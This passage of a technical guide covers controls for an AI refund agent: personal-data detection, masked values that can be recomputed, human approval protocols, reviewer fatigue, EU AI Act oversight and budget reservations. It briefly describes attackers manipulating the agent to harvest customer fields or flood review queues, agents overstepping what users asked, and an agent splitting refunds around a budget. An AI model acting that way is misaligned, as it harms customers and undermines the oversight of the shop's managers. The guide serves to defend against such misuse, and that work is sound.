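| Customer-service chats (Albanese and colleagues) | Presidio | 0.56 | 4,400 |
| The same chats | Google's DLP service | 0.65 | 3,500 |
| The same chats | A language model that replaces details with fakes | 0.99 | 100 |
| Tidy text (Zafar and Nowaczyk) | Presidio | 0.893 | 1,070 |
| Messy text | Presidio | 0.780 | 2,200 |
| Card numbers in messy text | Presidio | 0.700 | 3,000 |
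| Highly sensitive data (Vats and colleagues) | Presidio | 0.07 | 9,300 |
| The same data | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 2,300 |

Presidio's recall ranges from 0.07 to 0.893 here, so a vendor's single figure is a poor guide to how well a detector will work on the shop's messages. The row on card numbers is the most relevant. At that recall, if customers typed 100 card numbers a day, about 30 would reach the model. This estimate is rough because Zafar and Nowaczyk generated their 560 messy messages from only 56 templates.

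The 0.99 result came from instructing the model to replace nouns and all numbers, including dates and codes. This catches nearly all personal data because it changes nearly every specific detail. A refund agent that received "refund 240 euros" instead of "refund 180 euros" would be useless or harmful unless the host reliably translated every value back.

Scoring rules can also make a detector look better or worse than it is. Zafar and Nowaczyk counted an item as found if the detector marked any part of it with the right type, so a card number could count as found with half its digits still visible. They therefore call their results an optimistic upper bound for redaction. Requiring the right type can have the opposite effect. The small language model they tested was credited with finding only 54.3% of card numbers in messy text, largely because it labeled many of the others as US social security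 numbers. A handler that masks both types would still have hidden those.

Even the labels used to test detection of personal data are open to dispute. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) compares a public test set's original labels with a revised set. The original labels mark a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. In five categories, including card numbers, 59% to 86% of the items marked as personal in either set were marked only in the original. Two other language models checked a sample of these disputed items and agreed with Hsu and Berlin in about 70% of cases. Data sets also differ on whether the last four digits of a card count as a card number. The shop shows those digits on purpose, so a test that counts them would record an error when the shop follows its own policy.

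Hsu and Berlin's detector also flags a number that a customer calls a card number, even if its check digit is wrong. The shop should do the same, because a customer who mistypes one digit still reveals the other fifteen. The real number is then one of only 16 valid numbers that differ from the mistyped one by a single digit.

Running two detectors and masking whatever either finds reduces the number of misses. If their errors were independent, the two detectors with recalls of 0.700 and 0.543 on card numbers would together miss 0.300 × 0.457 ≈ 0.14, or about 1,400 in 10,000, compared with 3,000 for the better detector alone. The gain may be smaller in practice, since both can miss data in the same messy sentence. Choosing a better transformation does not reduce these misses. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026)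 points out that every replacement method that relies on the same detector has the same ceiling on its recall.

Detectors also hide things they shouldn't. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), only about a quarter of what Presidio flagged was personal data, because it mistook ordinary numbers in math lessons for identifiers. A detector could make the same mistake with the many order numbers, prices and model numbers in the shop's messages. In that study, language models that were told which parts of a message were mathematical raised up to 90% fewer false alarms than Presidio, with similar recall. The shop could likewise tell its detector what an order number looks like.

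### Working out a hidden value

A perfectly masked value may still be easy to calculate. Say Maria Lind has had three refunds this year, and the policy hides the amount of one because it would reveal which medical product she returned. The agent receives this:

| Refund | Amount in euros |
|---|---|
| Coffee machine | 150 |
| Headphones | 90 |
| Hidden | Hidden |
| Total | 300 |

The visible amounts sum to 240, so the hidden one is

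300 − (150 + 90) = 60

If the shop sells only one medical product at 60 euros, the agent can now identify it. The masking handler worked as intended, but it processed one field at a time and could not detect that the amount could be worked out from the total.

The shop could also hide the total. It could instead hide a second refund, so that the agent could work out only the sum of the two hidden amounts. Or it could round the total to the nearest hundred. A rounded total of 300 means the true total is between 250 and 350, so the hidden refund could be anything from 10 to 110 euros.

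An agent can work out a hidden value even when the total and the parts arrive separately. If one tool returned a total of 240 euros yesterday and another returns 300 today, the difference is again 60. An agent that can call many tools has many chances to combine such figures, and a language model can do the subtraction without being asked. Before publishing a mask, the shop should list every sum, average and balance that the agent's tools return and check whether any of them includes the hidden value.

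### When the agent needs a hidden value

Hiding data can also stop the agent from doing its job. Albanese and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 50 conversations before and after redaction. On questions that depended on a name, email address or similar detail, a method that only deleted text reached an accuracy of 0.26. The best method that used realistic fakes reached 0.96 after the researchers translated the fakes back to the original values. For an agent, replacing data with a token is therefore often better than deleting it.

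Stricter controls in general also reduce task completion. In Sigdel and Baral's simulations, task success fell from 0.356 without any policy to 0.067 under the strictest one. Redaction can explain only a small part of this drop. Success had already fallen to 0.133 under a policy that limited arguments and budgets but had no redaction, and the strictest policy added human approvals as well as redaction.

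The agent should at least be able to tell that a value exists and a policy hides it. Otherwise it might tell Maria Lind that the shop has no email address for her. Microsoft Copilot now shows its human users a standard message when a policy has restricted some content. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) reports that companies can add their own compliance link to the message. An agent needs the equivalent in a form it can use, such as the name of a tool for requesting the field.

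Many requests turn out not to need the value. To send a letter, the agent can use a token. To check whether a customer has given the right date of birth, it can call a tool that compares the two dates and returns only yes or no. But sometimes the model has to read the data. Suppose Maria Lind complains that she never receives the shop's emails, and the agent suspects a typing error in her address. It could send this request:

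```json
{
  "subject": {"type": "user", "id": "alice@example.com"},
  "action": {"name": "reveal_field"},
  "resource": {"type": "customer", "id": "cust-12345"},
  "context": {"field": "email", "case": "case-67890",
              "purpose": "undelivered_email"}
}
```

The decision point can allow or refuse this like any other tool call. Since the model wrote the purpose, the decision point should rely on facts from the shop's own systems instead:

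- Case 67890 is open, belongs to this customer and is about missing emails.
- The policy lists the email address as necessary for this kind of case.
- The customer has passed an identity check.
- A token, a comparison or a partly masked value would not be enough.

If all four hold, the gateway can release this one address for this one case. limecloud similarly recommends narrow grants with an expiry date. Expiry prevents a second read but does not remove the address from the model's context. The shop can limit this exposure by giving the task to a separate short session that returns only its finding, such as that the address ends in "exmaple.com".

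An attacker might use the same request path by sending a message that leads the agent to ask for the details of one customer after another. The shop should cap the number of fields an agent can request in a day and send unusual requests to a person. The agent should have no way to request the full card number, because the payment provider can refund the original payment without the agent having the number.

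## Requiring human review

When the agent tries to refund more than 200 euros, a manager has to decide whether to allow it, and the manager may not be available for hours. The system therefore has to pause the call, store it, and resume it after the decision.

Some systems pause the agent. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM software that scans the code an agent has written for sensitive tool calls and, if it finds one, pauses the run until a person confirms. This works well when the user is at the screen. But the shop's manager answers in the afternoon, and the gateway may restart in the meantime, so the pending request must be stored outside the running agent.

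### From denial to payment

*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) sets out how a denied request can go to a person and come back for a new decision. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group adopted this draft standard in June 2026. The draft shortens its name to ARAP, while the foundation's announcement uses AARP.

Say a customer returns a 250-euro coffee grinder. At 14:05 the agent asks for the refund, and the decision point answers:

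```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval-3310",
    "reason": "approval_required",
    "access_request": {
      "template": "refund_over_limit",
      "expires_at": "2026-09-02T14:15:00Z",
      "binding_token": "eyJhbGci..."
    }
  }
}
```

The `access_request` object marks the denial as requestable, meaning that somebody could still approve the refund. Without that object, the gateway must treat the denial as final. Even with it, the gateway must not pay yet. The rest goes like this:

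1. The gateway submits an access request, which repeats the user, the action, the order and the amount, and returns the binding token unchanged. The token is signed text in which the decision point recorded what it had refused.
2. The service that handles approvals compares the request with the token. If the gateway had been refused on one order and now asked about another, the service would reject the request. It would also reject anything that arrived after 14:15, which is the deadline for asking, not for the manager's answer.
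3. The service returns a task handle, an identifier with an address where the gateway can look up the status. The status is now "pending". The agent tells the customer that a manager will decide, and its session can end.
4. At 16:40 the manager approves. The gateway finds out by checking the status from time to time or through a notification from the service.
5. The gateway sends the refund to the decision point again, this time with a reference to the approval. The decision point evaluates it under the policy in force at 16:40 and returns true, and the gateway pays.

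The handle still works if the gateway restarts or another gateway takes over, as long as the new one has permission to act on the same task. If the gateway does not recognize the status, it must assume that nobody has approved.

The obligations belong to the last step, the decision at 16:40. The 14:05 decision was a denial, so there was no payment to reserve money for or receipt to mask. The 16:40 decision is a complete new one, and the shop's policy should attach `log`, `mask`, `reserve` and `retain` to it as it would for any other refund.

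An approval form may ask for a business reason. If the gateway does not have one, McGuinness forbids it to make one up. This matters because a language model could quickly write a convincing reason. The profile leaves out the manager's side, including how managers find pending requests and what they see. One product that follows the profile could show the manager the order and the customer's history, while another could show only an order number.

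### Why an approval does not grant access

Between 14:05 and 16:40, a colleague may have refunded the same customer by phone, or the fraud team may have blocked the account. The manager probably wouldn't know about either, but the decision point can check for them. McGuinness therefore treats the approval as one more input to the decision, like the user's role.

There is also a security reason. The approval reference passes through the gateway, where an intruder might copy it. If the reference alone were enough, anyone who held it could attach it to a different refund. The decision point must instead verify that the approval belongs to this caller, user, action and order. When it refuses despite an approval, it should return one of these reasons, so that the gateway doesn't just keep trying:

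| Reason | Example in the shop | What the gateway should do |
|---|---|---|
| `approval_expired` | The manager approved on Tuesday, and the gateway tries to pay on Thursday | Ask for a new approval |
| `out_of_scope` | The amount is now 290 euros | Ask for a new approval |
| `grant_pending` | The approval is valid, but another system has not recorded it yet | Try again shortly |
| `policy_denied` | The fraud team has blocked the account since | Stop |
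| `approval_unverifiable` | The decision point cannot find or verify the approval | Stop |

### Rules for a valid approval

Saha's AADP draft has its own verdict for review, `propose`, and stricter rules for what happens next. Each of them prevents a particular mistake.

#### The approval covers exact arguments

Suppose the manager approves a refund of 250 euros, but the customer then mentions a spare part and the agent changes the refund to 290. Under Saha's rules, the approval must be for an equivalent action. If it isn't, the decision point proceeds as if there were no approval, so the 290-euro request goes back to the manager. Without this rule, an attacker could get a small refund approved and then raise the amount.

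In the OpenID profile, the same protection depends on which items the decision point lists as relevant. An approval always binds to the user, the action and the resource, but it binds to items in the request's `context`, where the shop puts the amount, only if the decision point lists them. McGuinness requires the decision point to list every item that matters to the decision. If the shop's developers forget `amount`, the approval for this order will match a refund of any size, and no component will report an error.

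The comparison is also literal, so "250.0" does not match "250.00", and every component should write amounts the same way. A refund of 230 euros would not match an approval for 250 euros either, although the manager would probably not object. The shop can allow smaller refunds by recording the approval as "up to 250 euros". A refund of 190 euros falls under the automatic limit and needs no approval.

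#### It works once

A second refund of 250 euros on the same order has the same arguments as the first, so the previous rule would not stop it. Saha requires the decision point to mark an approval as used when it decides the resumed request. The OpenID profile does not require this, and its approvals typically cover a whole class of later requests. That makes sense for reading a document all afternoon but not for payments, so a shop that uses the profile has to add the single-use rule itself.

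Under Saha's rule, the approval is used up before the refund is sent. If the payment provider then times out, the gateway should check whether the refund went through instead of asking the manager to approve it again.

#### It expires

An approval needs a deadline for the manager's answer and another for the payment. Without the first, a manager clearing old requests on Friday could approve a refund for a customer who accepted a replacement on Wednesday. Without the second, the agent could make the payment months after the approval. In McGuinness's example, an approval lasts four hours. For refunds, a day to answer and an hour to pay seems reasonable.

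#### The decision point evaluates the action again

Saha's example is a kill switch, which stops all agent actions at once. If somebody uses it after the manager approves the refund but before the payment, the refund must not go out. The resumed call also needs a new request identifier, because the decision point would keep returning its stored answer, `propose`, for the old one, and the refund would never go out.

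#### Limits come before the question

If the grinder cost 220 euros and the policy caps refunds at the purchase price, the decision point should deny a 250-euro refund without requesting human review. Otherwise the manager spends three minutes on a refund that the system will refuse anyway. Managers who often see this happen will conclude that their answers make no difference.

The manager must also have the authority to approve the request. McGuinness does not count an approval if the approver lacks authority over the resource, or if they made the request themselves and are not allowed to approve their own. Saha requires separate credentials for requesting decisions and for approving actions. If the gateway's key could do both, anyone who stole it could approve their own refunds.

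### What agents did after an approval or a refusal

These rules help only if the software acts on the answer. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether approved work gets done and refused work does not. A system can fail at either, and one that never did anything would get a perfect score on refusals. At any point in a run, the work still owed is

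P = A \ D

where A is the set of actions that the latest decision authorizes and D is the set already completed. If a person approves A₁ and refuses A₂, the agent must finish A₁ and leave A₂ alone. The researchers checked the resulting data in the test systems, not the agent's own account of what it had done.

A decision can get lost in the model that chooses the next call, the framework that pauses and resumes the agent, or the workflow that connects the answer to an action.

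| Tested part | After approval | After refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, 100 retail cases each | 293 of 300 runs completed | No refused action in 300 runs |
| CrewAI, an agent framework, resuming after a pause | 336 of 672 actions completed | No refused action in 672 runs |
| 59 public workflows built with the automation tool n8n | All 59 acted, as the selection required | 4 of 59 acted anyway |

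#### The models

The retail cases involved cancellations, exchanges and address changes, so they resemble the shop's work. GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96 of 100 approved cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100. In most of the seven failures, the agent was too cautious. In one, it cancelled the first of two approved orders and then asked again about the second. In another, it stopped to mention a price difference, which a customer might well want to know about.

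In 72 further runs, the researchers gave the agents a reason to go ahead despite a refusal, such as an urgent deadline or an older and broader approval. The agents left out the refused action every time and still finished the other work they were allowed to do.

In another 3,300 approved runs, the models left 68 unfinished, about 2%. One of the five prompt versions tested added a running list of approved and completed actions, and with it all three models finished all 150 of their runs. The differences on matching tasks were too small to rule out chance, but such a list adds little overhead, and the gateway can keep it without relying on the model.

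#### The frameworks

CrewAI recorded the approvals correctly, but after certain pauses involving parallel steps or branches, it failed to schedule the approved action again, and half of the approved work was never done. When the researchers corrected the scheduling in a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions went through. Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one of two cancellations when a person approved both and the answers arrived together. This happened in all three tasks and with every model. No approved work was lost when the answers were sent separately or when an approval was combined with a refusal.

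Tests with the Agno framework are the most worrying for a business that pays out money. In one test, a user approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account, but another payment then used part of the reserve. The transfer still went out in all four approved runs with each model. In a second test, the user withdrew the approved transfer and approved a different one, but the old transfer still went out in four runs with each model. A fresh evaluation just before the payment is meant to catch both mistakes.

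#### The workflows

Three of the four faulty n8n workflows never checked whether approval had been given. After a refusal, one still sent the customer a reply, one queued a video for production, and one published a social media post. The fourth followed the correct path for refusals but then wrote "Approved" into the record. All four contained an approval step, so checking only that the step existed would not have caught the faults.

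Deng and colleagues picked cases likely to reveal faults, and many runs repeat the same few tasks, so the percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use. The study is still good evidence about where to look for faults. The models almost always respected a refusal, while some of the software around them lost approvals or ignored refusals. A shop can repeat the basic test in an afternoon by approving a test refund, refusing an identical one and checking both at the payment provider.

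### Do people read what they approve?

The main objection to human review is that people click "approve" without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures alone are weak evidence, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. The same users' 39% rejection rate for plans Claude showed them is more telling. Plans give people more to disagree about, but users evidently can say no when they stop to read.

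Measuring reviewers' accuracy requires knowing which requests are bad, so Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the study to support a product change that replaced most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no projects at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. That matters less for the decline during a session, because the testers' stakes were the same throughout.

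Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got a better result with people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. The prompts were few and in plain language, and more than a third should have been refused, all of which probably helped. People may also have approved some of the seven actions deliberately. For example, 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome.

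Another group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who reviewed each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions individually, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

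Human review also depends on what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through without a prompt, often to avoid hundreds of questions per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

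The shop's software should therefore not stop asking managers about a type of refund just because they have approved the last 50. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and deadline pressure rather than growing trust.

### The working day of a reviewer

Suppose the shop's agents make 2,000 calls a day and a careful review takes three minutes. If the policy sends 5% of calls to a person, that makes

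2,000 × 0.05 × 3 = 300 minutes, or 5 hours a day.

At 20% it makes

2,000 × 0.20 × 3 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours a day.

Five hours of review takes up most of one person's working day, and twenty hours requires two and a half people who do nothing else. If the shop has only one reviewer, that person can still get through all 400 requests in under three and a half hours by spending 30 seconds on each, and the log will record 400 proper approvals.

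More review can even make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability r falls with the number of reviews ℓ:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer's accuracy is 100% for the first C reviews, then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With C = 25 and a deliberately difficult set of 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything. When an automated filter sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The filter let some dangerous actions through, but the reviewer was less fatigued when checking the rest.

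Turan assumed this curve and did not measure it on people, so only its general shape is useful. Under the curve with C = 50, one person doing all 100 of the shop's daily reviews would catch about 76% of bad requests. Two people doing 50 each would catch all of them, though real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh.

An agent can also flood the review queue, by accident or because somebody has manipulated the agent. Saha recommends limiting how many approval requests an agent may create and removing requests that pass a deadline. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load per reviewer. Once the queue exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

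### Making review worth the time

#### Asking about fewer actions

The most effective remedy is to keep routine calls away from reviewers. The shop could sort its calls like this:

| Call | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Read an order or the opening hours | Runs without review |
| Refund up to 200 euros | Runs if the daily budget allows it |
| Refund above 200 euros, or reveal a hidden email address | Waits for a manager |
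| Refund more than the purchase price, or refund somebody else's order | Denied without asking anyone |

*PegasusAI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) uses similar tiers for agents on shared scientific computers. Agents can read without approval and edit freely in the user's own folders, but they need approval for other changes and for every computing job they submit.

Saha puts more weight on whether an action can be undone. The draft sends an action to a person if there is no registered way to reverse it, and it advises against relying on reversals that depend on someone else. Under a strict reading, the 180-euro refund would need review, because the customer would have to send the money back. With its 200-euro limit, the shop accepts some small losses in return for far fewer reviews, and the daily budget caps those losses. This trade is sensible for refunds but would not be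 for deleting customer accounts.

An automated reviewer can further shorten the queue for human review. The one in Claude Code automatically allows read-only tools and edits inside the project, and judges everything else. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. Anthropic said it does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, so the shop should use such a filter to choose which medium-risk calls a person reviews, and still send every large refund to a manager.

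A single decision can also cover several steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves a plan once instead of approving each action. The shop's manager could approve "refund 250 euros and send a replacement filter" as one request. The approval would still have to list the exact calls, or the agent could add others later.

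#### Showing the effect

Instead of `issue_refund(A-5602, 250.00)`, the manager should see something like this:

```text
Refund 250.00 euros to Maria Lind for a coffee grinder
Purchase price: 250.00 euros     Returned: yes, received 1 September
Earlier refunds this year: 3, total 300.00 euros
Can the shop reverse this? Only if the customer pays the money back
```

Every line of the summary should come from the shop's own systems. If the agent wrote it, a manipulated agent could describe a bad refund as routine.

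Better displays may not improve reviewers' decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked an agent's work with a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. Managers who say they like a new review screen may therefore be no better at catching bad refunds.

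The shop can check how carefully its manager reviews refunds by planting errors, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. Each week, the shop adds a few fake refunds that a careful manager would refuse and counts how many the manager approves. The gateway must recognize the fakes and never pay them.

#### Checking a sample afterwards

For the calls that run without review, a person can check a random sample the next day. If 1% of them are wrong and somebody checks 40, which takes two hours, the chance of finding at least one error is

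1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

After five days and 200 checks, the chance of having found at least one error is about 0.87, provided the checker recognizes an error on sight. Sampling can reveal a faulty rule before it costs much money, but it can't stop a bad refund. It also needs a complete log, which many teams do not have. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, only 20% logged or audited what the agents did.

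#### Adding a second reviewer

Two people help a great deal if both pay attention. If each catches 90% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 99%. If each catches only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, together they catch

1 − 0.864² ≈ 0.25

and three quarters of the bad requests still get through. The real figure could be lower, because each may rely on the other to read carefully. A second review also doubles the working time, so the shop should keep it for rare and expensive cases, such as refunds above 2,000 euros, and hide the first manager's answer from the second.

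### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The refund agent probably isn't one, and the duties do not start before December 2027. The article requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider either builds them in or specifies them for the organization that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

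- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. The closest it comes is for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police, migration and border uses are exempt.

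If the shop's agent did become high-risk, an approval button alone would be weak evidence of effective oversight. A company whose reviewer answers 400 requests a day at 30 seconds each would struggle to argue that it had dealt with automation bias. It would have a much better case if it could show results from testing reviewers with planted errors, a limit on each reviewer's workload and a stop button that staff have practiced using.

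## Enforcing spending, rate and time limits

Enforcing a limit on a total, such as 1,000 euros a day or ten refunds an hour, requires keeping track of earlier refunds. A manager who approves a 250-euro refund is judging only that refund and may not know how much the shop has already paid out that day, so the approval doesn't ensure that the refund fits within the daily budget.

Every enforcement point has to use the same count. If each of the shop's 40 gateways kept its own total and stopped at 1,000 euros, together they could pay out 40,000. Dividing the budget equally would leave each gateway with 25 euros, too little for most refunds. The count should therefore be kept in one place, normally the decision point. In the September revision of the AADP draft, Saha allows only one logical decision point for all the gateways under common control. The decision point may run on several servers,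 but they must act as one so that no two can reserve the same money.

### Two refunds at the same moment

Suppose 300 euros remain in today's budget and two customers each ask for 180. Two agents handle the requests, and the decision point checks them almost simultaneously:

| Time | Refund A | Refund B | Budget on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15:02.00 | Check finds 300 euros and passes | | 300 |
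| 10:15:02.01 | | Check finds 300 euros and passes | 300 |
| 10:15:04 | Gateway pays 180 | | 120 |
| 10:15:05 | | Gateway pays 180 | −60 |

Both checks were correct when they ran, but the shop has overspent by

2 × 180 − 300 = 60 euros.

Programmers call this a race condition. The overspending grows with the number of simultaneous calls, so ten calls would pay out 1,800 euros and exceed the budget by 1,500. Agents can cause this because one agent may send several tool calls in parallel and many agents work at once, whereas an employee who issues refunds one at a time never will.

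It is easy to design a system that leaves a gap between checking a budget and updating it. Sigdel and Baral's published enforcement algorithm evaluates the policy against the current budgets, runs the tool, and then updates the budgets. This works for one call at a time, but with parallel calls, others can be checked against the old budgets while the tool runs, which for a payment may take several seconds.

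A reservation closes the gap by checking the budget and setting the money aside in one step that nothing can interrupt. In a database, this can be a single command:

```sql
UPDATE budgets
SET available = available - 180
WHERE name = 'refunds-daily' AND available >= 180;
```

For refund A, the command changes one row and leaves 120 euros. For refund B, it changes no rows because 120 is less than 180, so the decision point refuses the refund. If a programmer split the command into one query that reads the budget and a later one that subtracts the amount, the race condition would return.

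In AADP, the refusal can include details of the budget:

```json
"budget": {"name": "refunds-daily", "dimension": "EUR",
           "limit": "1000.00", "remaining": "120.00", "window": "24h"}
```

The agent can then tell the customer that the refund has to wait until tomorrow. The `remaining` field might also lead a helpful agent to refund 120 euros today and 60 tomorrow. If the shop doesn't want that, the gateway should withhold the figure from the agent.

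Reservations sometimes cause the agent to refuse a refund that the budget could have covered. If refund A fails at the payment provider, its 180 euros become available again, but the agent has already refused refund B. Keeping to the budget is worth a short delay to a refund.

### Decide, act, report

AADP divides each action into two exchanges with the decision point, one before the payment and one after:

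1. The gateway sends a "decide" request with the action, the amount and a unique request identifier.
2. The decision point evaluates the policy, reserves 180 euros and stores the intention. Only then does it return a permit.
3. The gateway pays the refund.
4. The gateway sends a "report" with one of four outcomes: `success`, `failure`, `timeout` or `not_attempted`.
5. The decision point stores the result and links it to the permit.

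Saha forbids combining the two exchanges into one call, because the decision point would have to wait for a payment it does not control. If the network loses a reply and the gateway repeats its "decide" request with the same identifier, the decision point returns its original answer and does not reserve another 180 euros.

Each permit requires one report, which must come after the payment. Saha lists an experimental gateway for the LiteLLM software that instead reports as soon as it receives the permit. The payment's outcome is still unknown at that point, so a failed refund could stay in the records as a success.

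The bookkeeping takes little time. In Saha's own measurements of onedoor, the draft's reference implementation, a full cycle of deciding and reporting took about half a millisecond. One machine completed roughly 1,940 cycles per second, while the shop's agents make 2,000 calls a day.

#### Several budgets at once

A refund can count against more than one budget. Say the shop also limits refunds to 400 euros per customer per year, and this customer has already received 300. The daily budget has 300 euros left, but the customer's yearly budget has only 100.

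A program that handled the budgets one at a time would reserve 180 euros from the daily budget and then fail on the customer's budget. Unless it undid the first reservation, the 180 euros would stay reserved for a refund that can never happen. Saha therefore requires the decision point to check every budget before reserving from any of them, and to leave all the totals unchanged if one check fails. Databases can do this with a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail.

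#### Permits that nobody reports

Reservations create a new way to stop the shop's refunds. Suppose the day starts with 1,000 euros and a faulty gateway requests a permit for 180, crashes before paying, and restarts. After five rounds, the decision point has reserved

5 × 180 = 900 euros

and refuses every further refund above 100. No customer has received anything, and the payment provider's records look normal. Somebody who stole the gateway's credentials could do the same on purpose with five requests.

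The decision point should not quietly release old reservations, because some of those payments may have gone out. Saha's draft addresses this with the `execute_within` obligation, which sets a deadline on the permit. If the deadline is two minutes and no report arrives in time, the decision point adds an expiry entry to the audit record, releases the 180 euros and treats the permit as void. The draft recommends a deadline for every permit that reserves money. An operator who leaves it out must document another way to recover reservations.

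A deadline limits the harm from a single burst of requests, but an attacker can keep requesting permits. Five new permits every two minutes, or 3,600 a day, would keep 900 euros blocked all day. The shop can prevent this by limiting each agent and each gateway credential to, say, two open permits, which can hold at most 400 euros under the 200-euro rule. It should also alert someone when expiry entries become frequent, since a working gateway reports nearly every permit.

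### When nobody knows whether the customer was paid

If the gateway crashes after sending the 180 euros but before the reply arrives, it restarts with a permit that has no result, and the customer may or may not have the money.

Sending a refund again without checking whether the first one went through could pay the customer twice. Saha considers this kind of blind retry the most likely way for a controlled system to repeat a serious action. Customers usually complain about a missing refund, but few will report a second one, so the shop may never learn of the error.

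Three different guarantees are easy to confuse here:

- One permit allows at most one attempt.
- Each request has one recorded decision, and each permit has one recorded result.
- The customer receives the money at most once.

AADP provides the first two. It cannot provide the third alone, because the payment happens in another company's system.

The idempotency key, by which the provider recognizes a repeated request, fills this gap. The shop has so far sent the identifier `dec-7041` itself as the key. Saha now advises against giving an outside system the permit's own identifier for this purpose, because the authorization system would then become tied to the provider's rules for keys. The gateway can calculate a separate key from the permit instead:

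```python
key = sha256("refund-payment:" + permit_id)
```

The same permit always gives the same key, even after a restart.

The key prevents a duplicate payment only if the provider supports it and stores it for long enough. If the provider deletes keys after 24 hours, a retry two days later counts as a new payment. The agent can also cause a second payment by accident if it receives a general error and calls `issue_refund` again, because the gateway then obtains a new permit and calculates a new key. Instead of a general error, the gateway should tell the agent that the outcome is unknown and that it must not repeat the call. The decision point should also refuse another refund on the same order until somebody has resolved the first.

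If the provider offers no such key, Saha requires the gateway to report `timeout` unless it can confirm that the payment did not happen. Staff or a scheduled job then compares the shop's records with the provider's.

#### A crash and an expired reservation

The rule for releasing unreported reservations can bring the overspending back. Suppose 300 euros remain and the decision point reserves 180 of them for a refund:

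| Time | Event | Budget on record | Money really left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15:02 | Decision point reserves 180 euros | 120 | 300 |
| 10:15:04 | Provider pays; gateway crashes without reporting | 120 | 120 |
| 10:17:02 | Deadline passes; decision point releases the reservation | 300 | 120 |
| 10:20:00 | Another refund of 180 euros passes the check | 120 | −60 |

The shop is 60 euros over its budget again. To prevent this, a restarted gateway or its standby should look for permits without a result and report `timeout` for each before the deadline. In onedoor, the automatic release skips any permit with a report, so the 180 euros still count as used. If the report comes too late, the job that finds the payment must subtract the amount from the budget again.

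A longer deadline gives the gateway more time to recover but lets abandoned permits block the budget for longer. For refunds that normally take two seconds, ten minutes seems a reasonable compromise if the shop also limits the number of open permits. The gateway should stop sending payments shortly before the deadline, because the provider might complete one just after the decision point returns the reserved money to the budget.

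### Rates and time windows

A rate limit counts calls instead of money, which makes it useful against an agent that repeats a failing call in a loop. Sigdel and Baral measured excess calls by dividing the number of calls their simulated software made by the smallest number the task required. The ratio was 3.34 when the policy only listed allowed and forbidden tools, and 1.69 when it also had budgets and limits on arguments. Budgets probably explain part of the drop, but the stricter policy also blocked many tasks before they could finish.

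Rate limits should count failed attempts too, because ten failed payments in a minute are a better sign of trouble than ten successful ones. A spending limit should count what the shop has paid plus what it has reserved.

The length and start of the period also matter. If the daily budget resets at midnight, agents could pay out 1,000 euros at 23:55 and another 1,000 at 00:05. A rolling window covering the previous 24 hours prevents this, but the decision point then has to store the time of every refund instead of a single total. For the shop, a midnight reset with an hourly limit of 300 euros would be simpler and nearly as safe.

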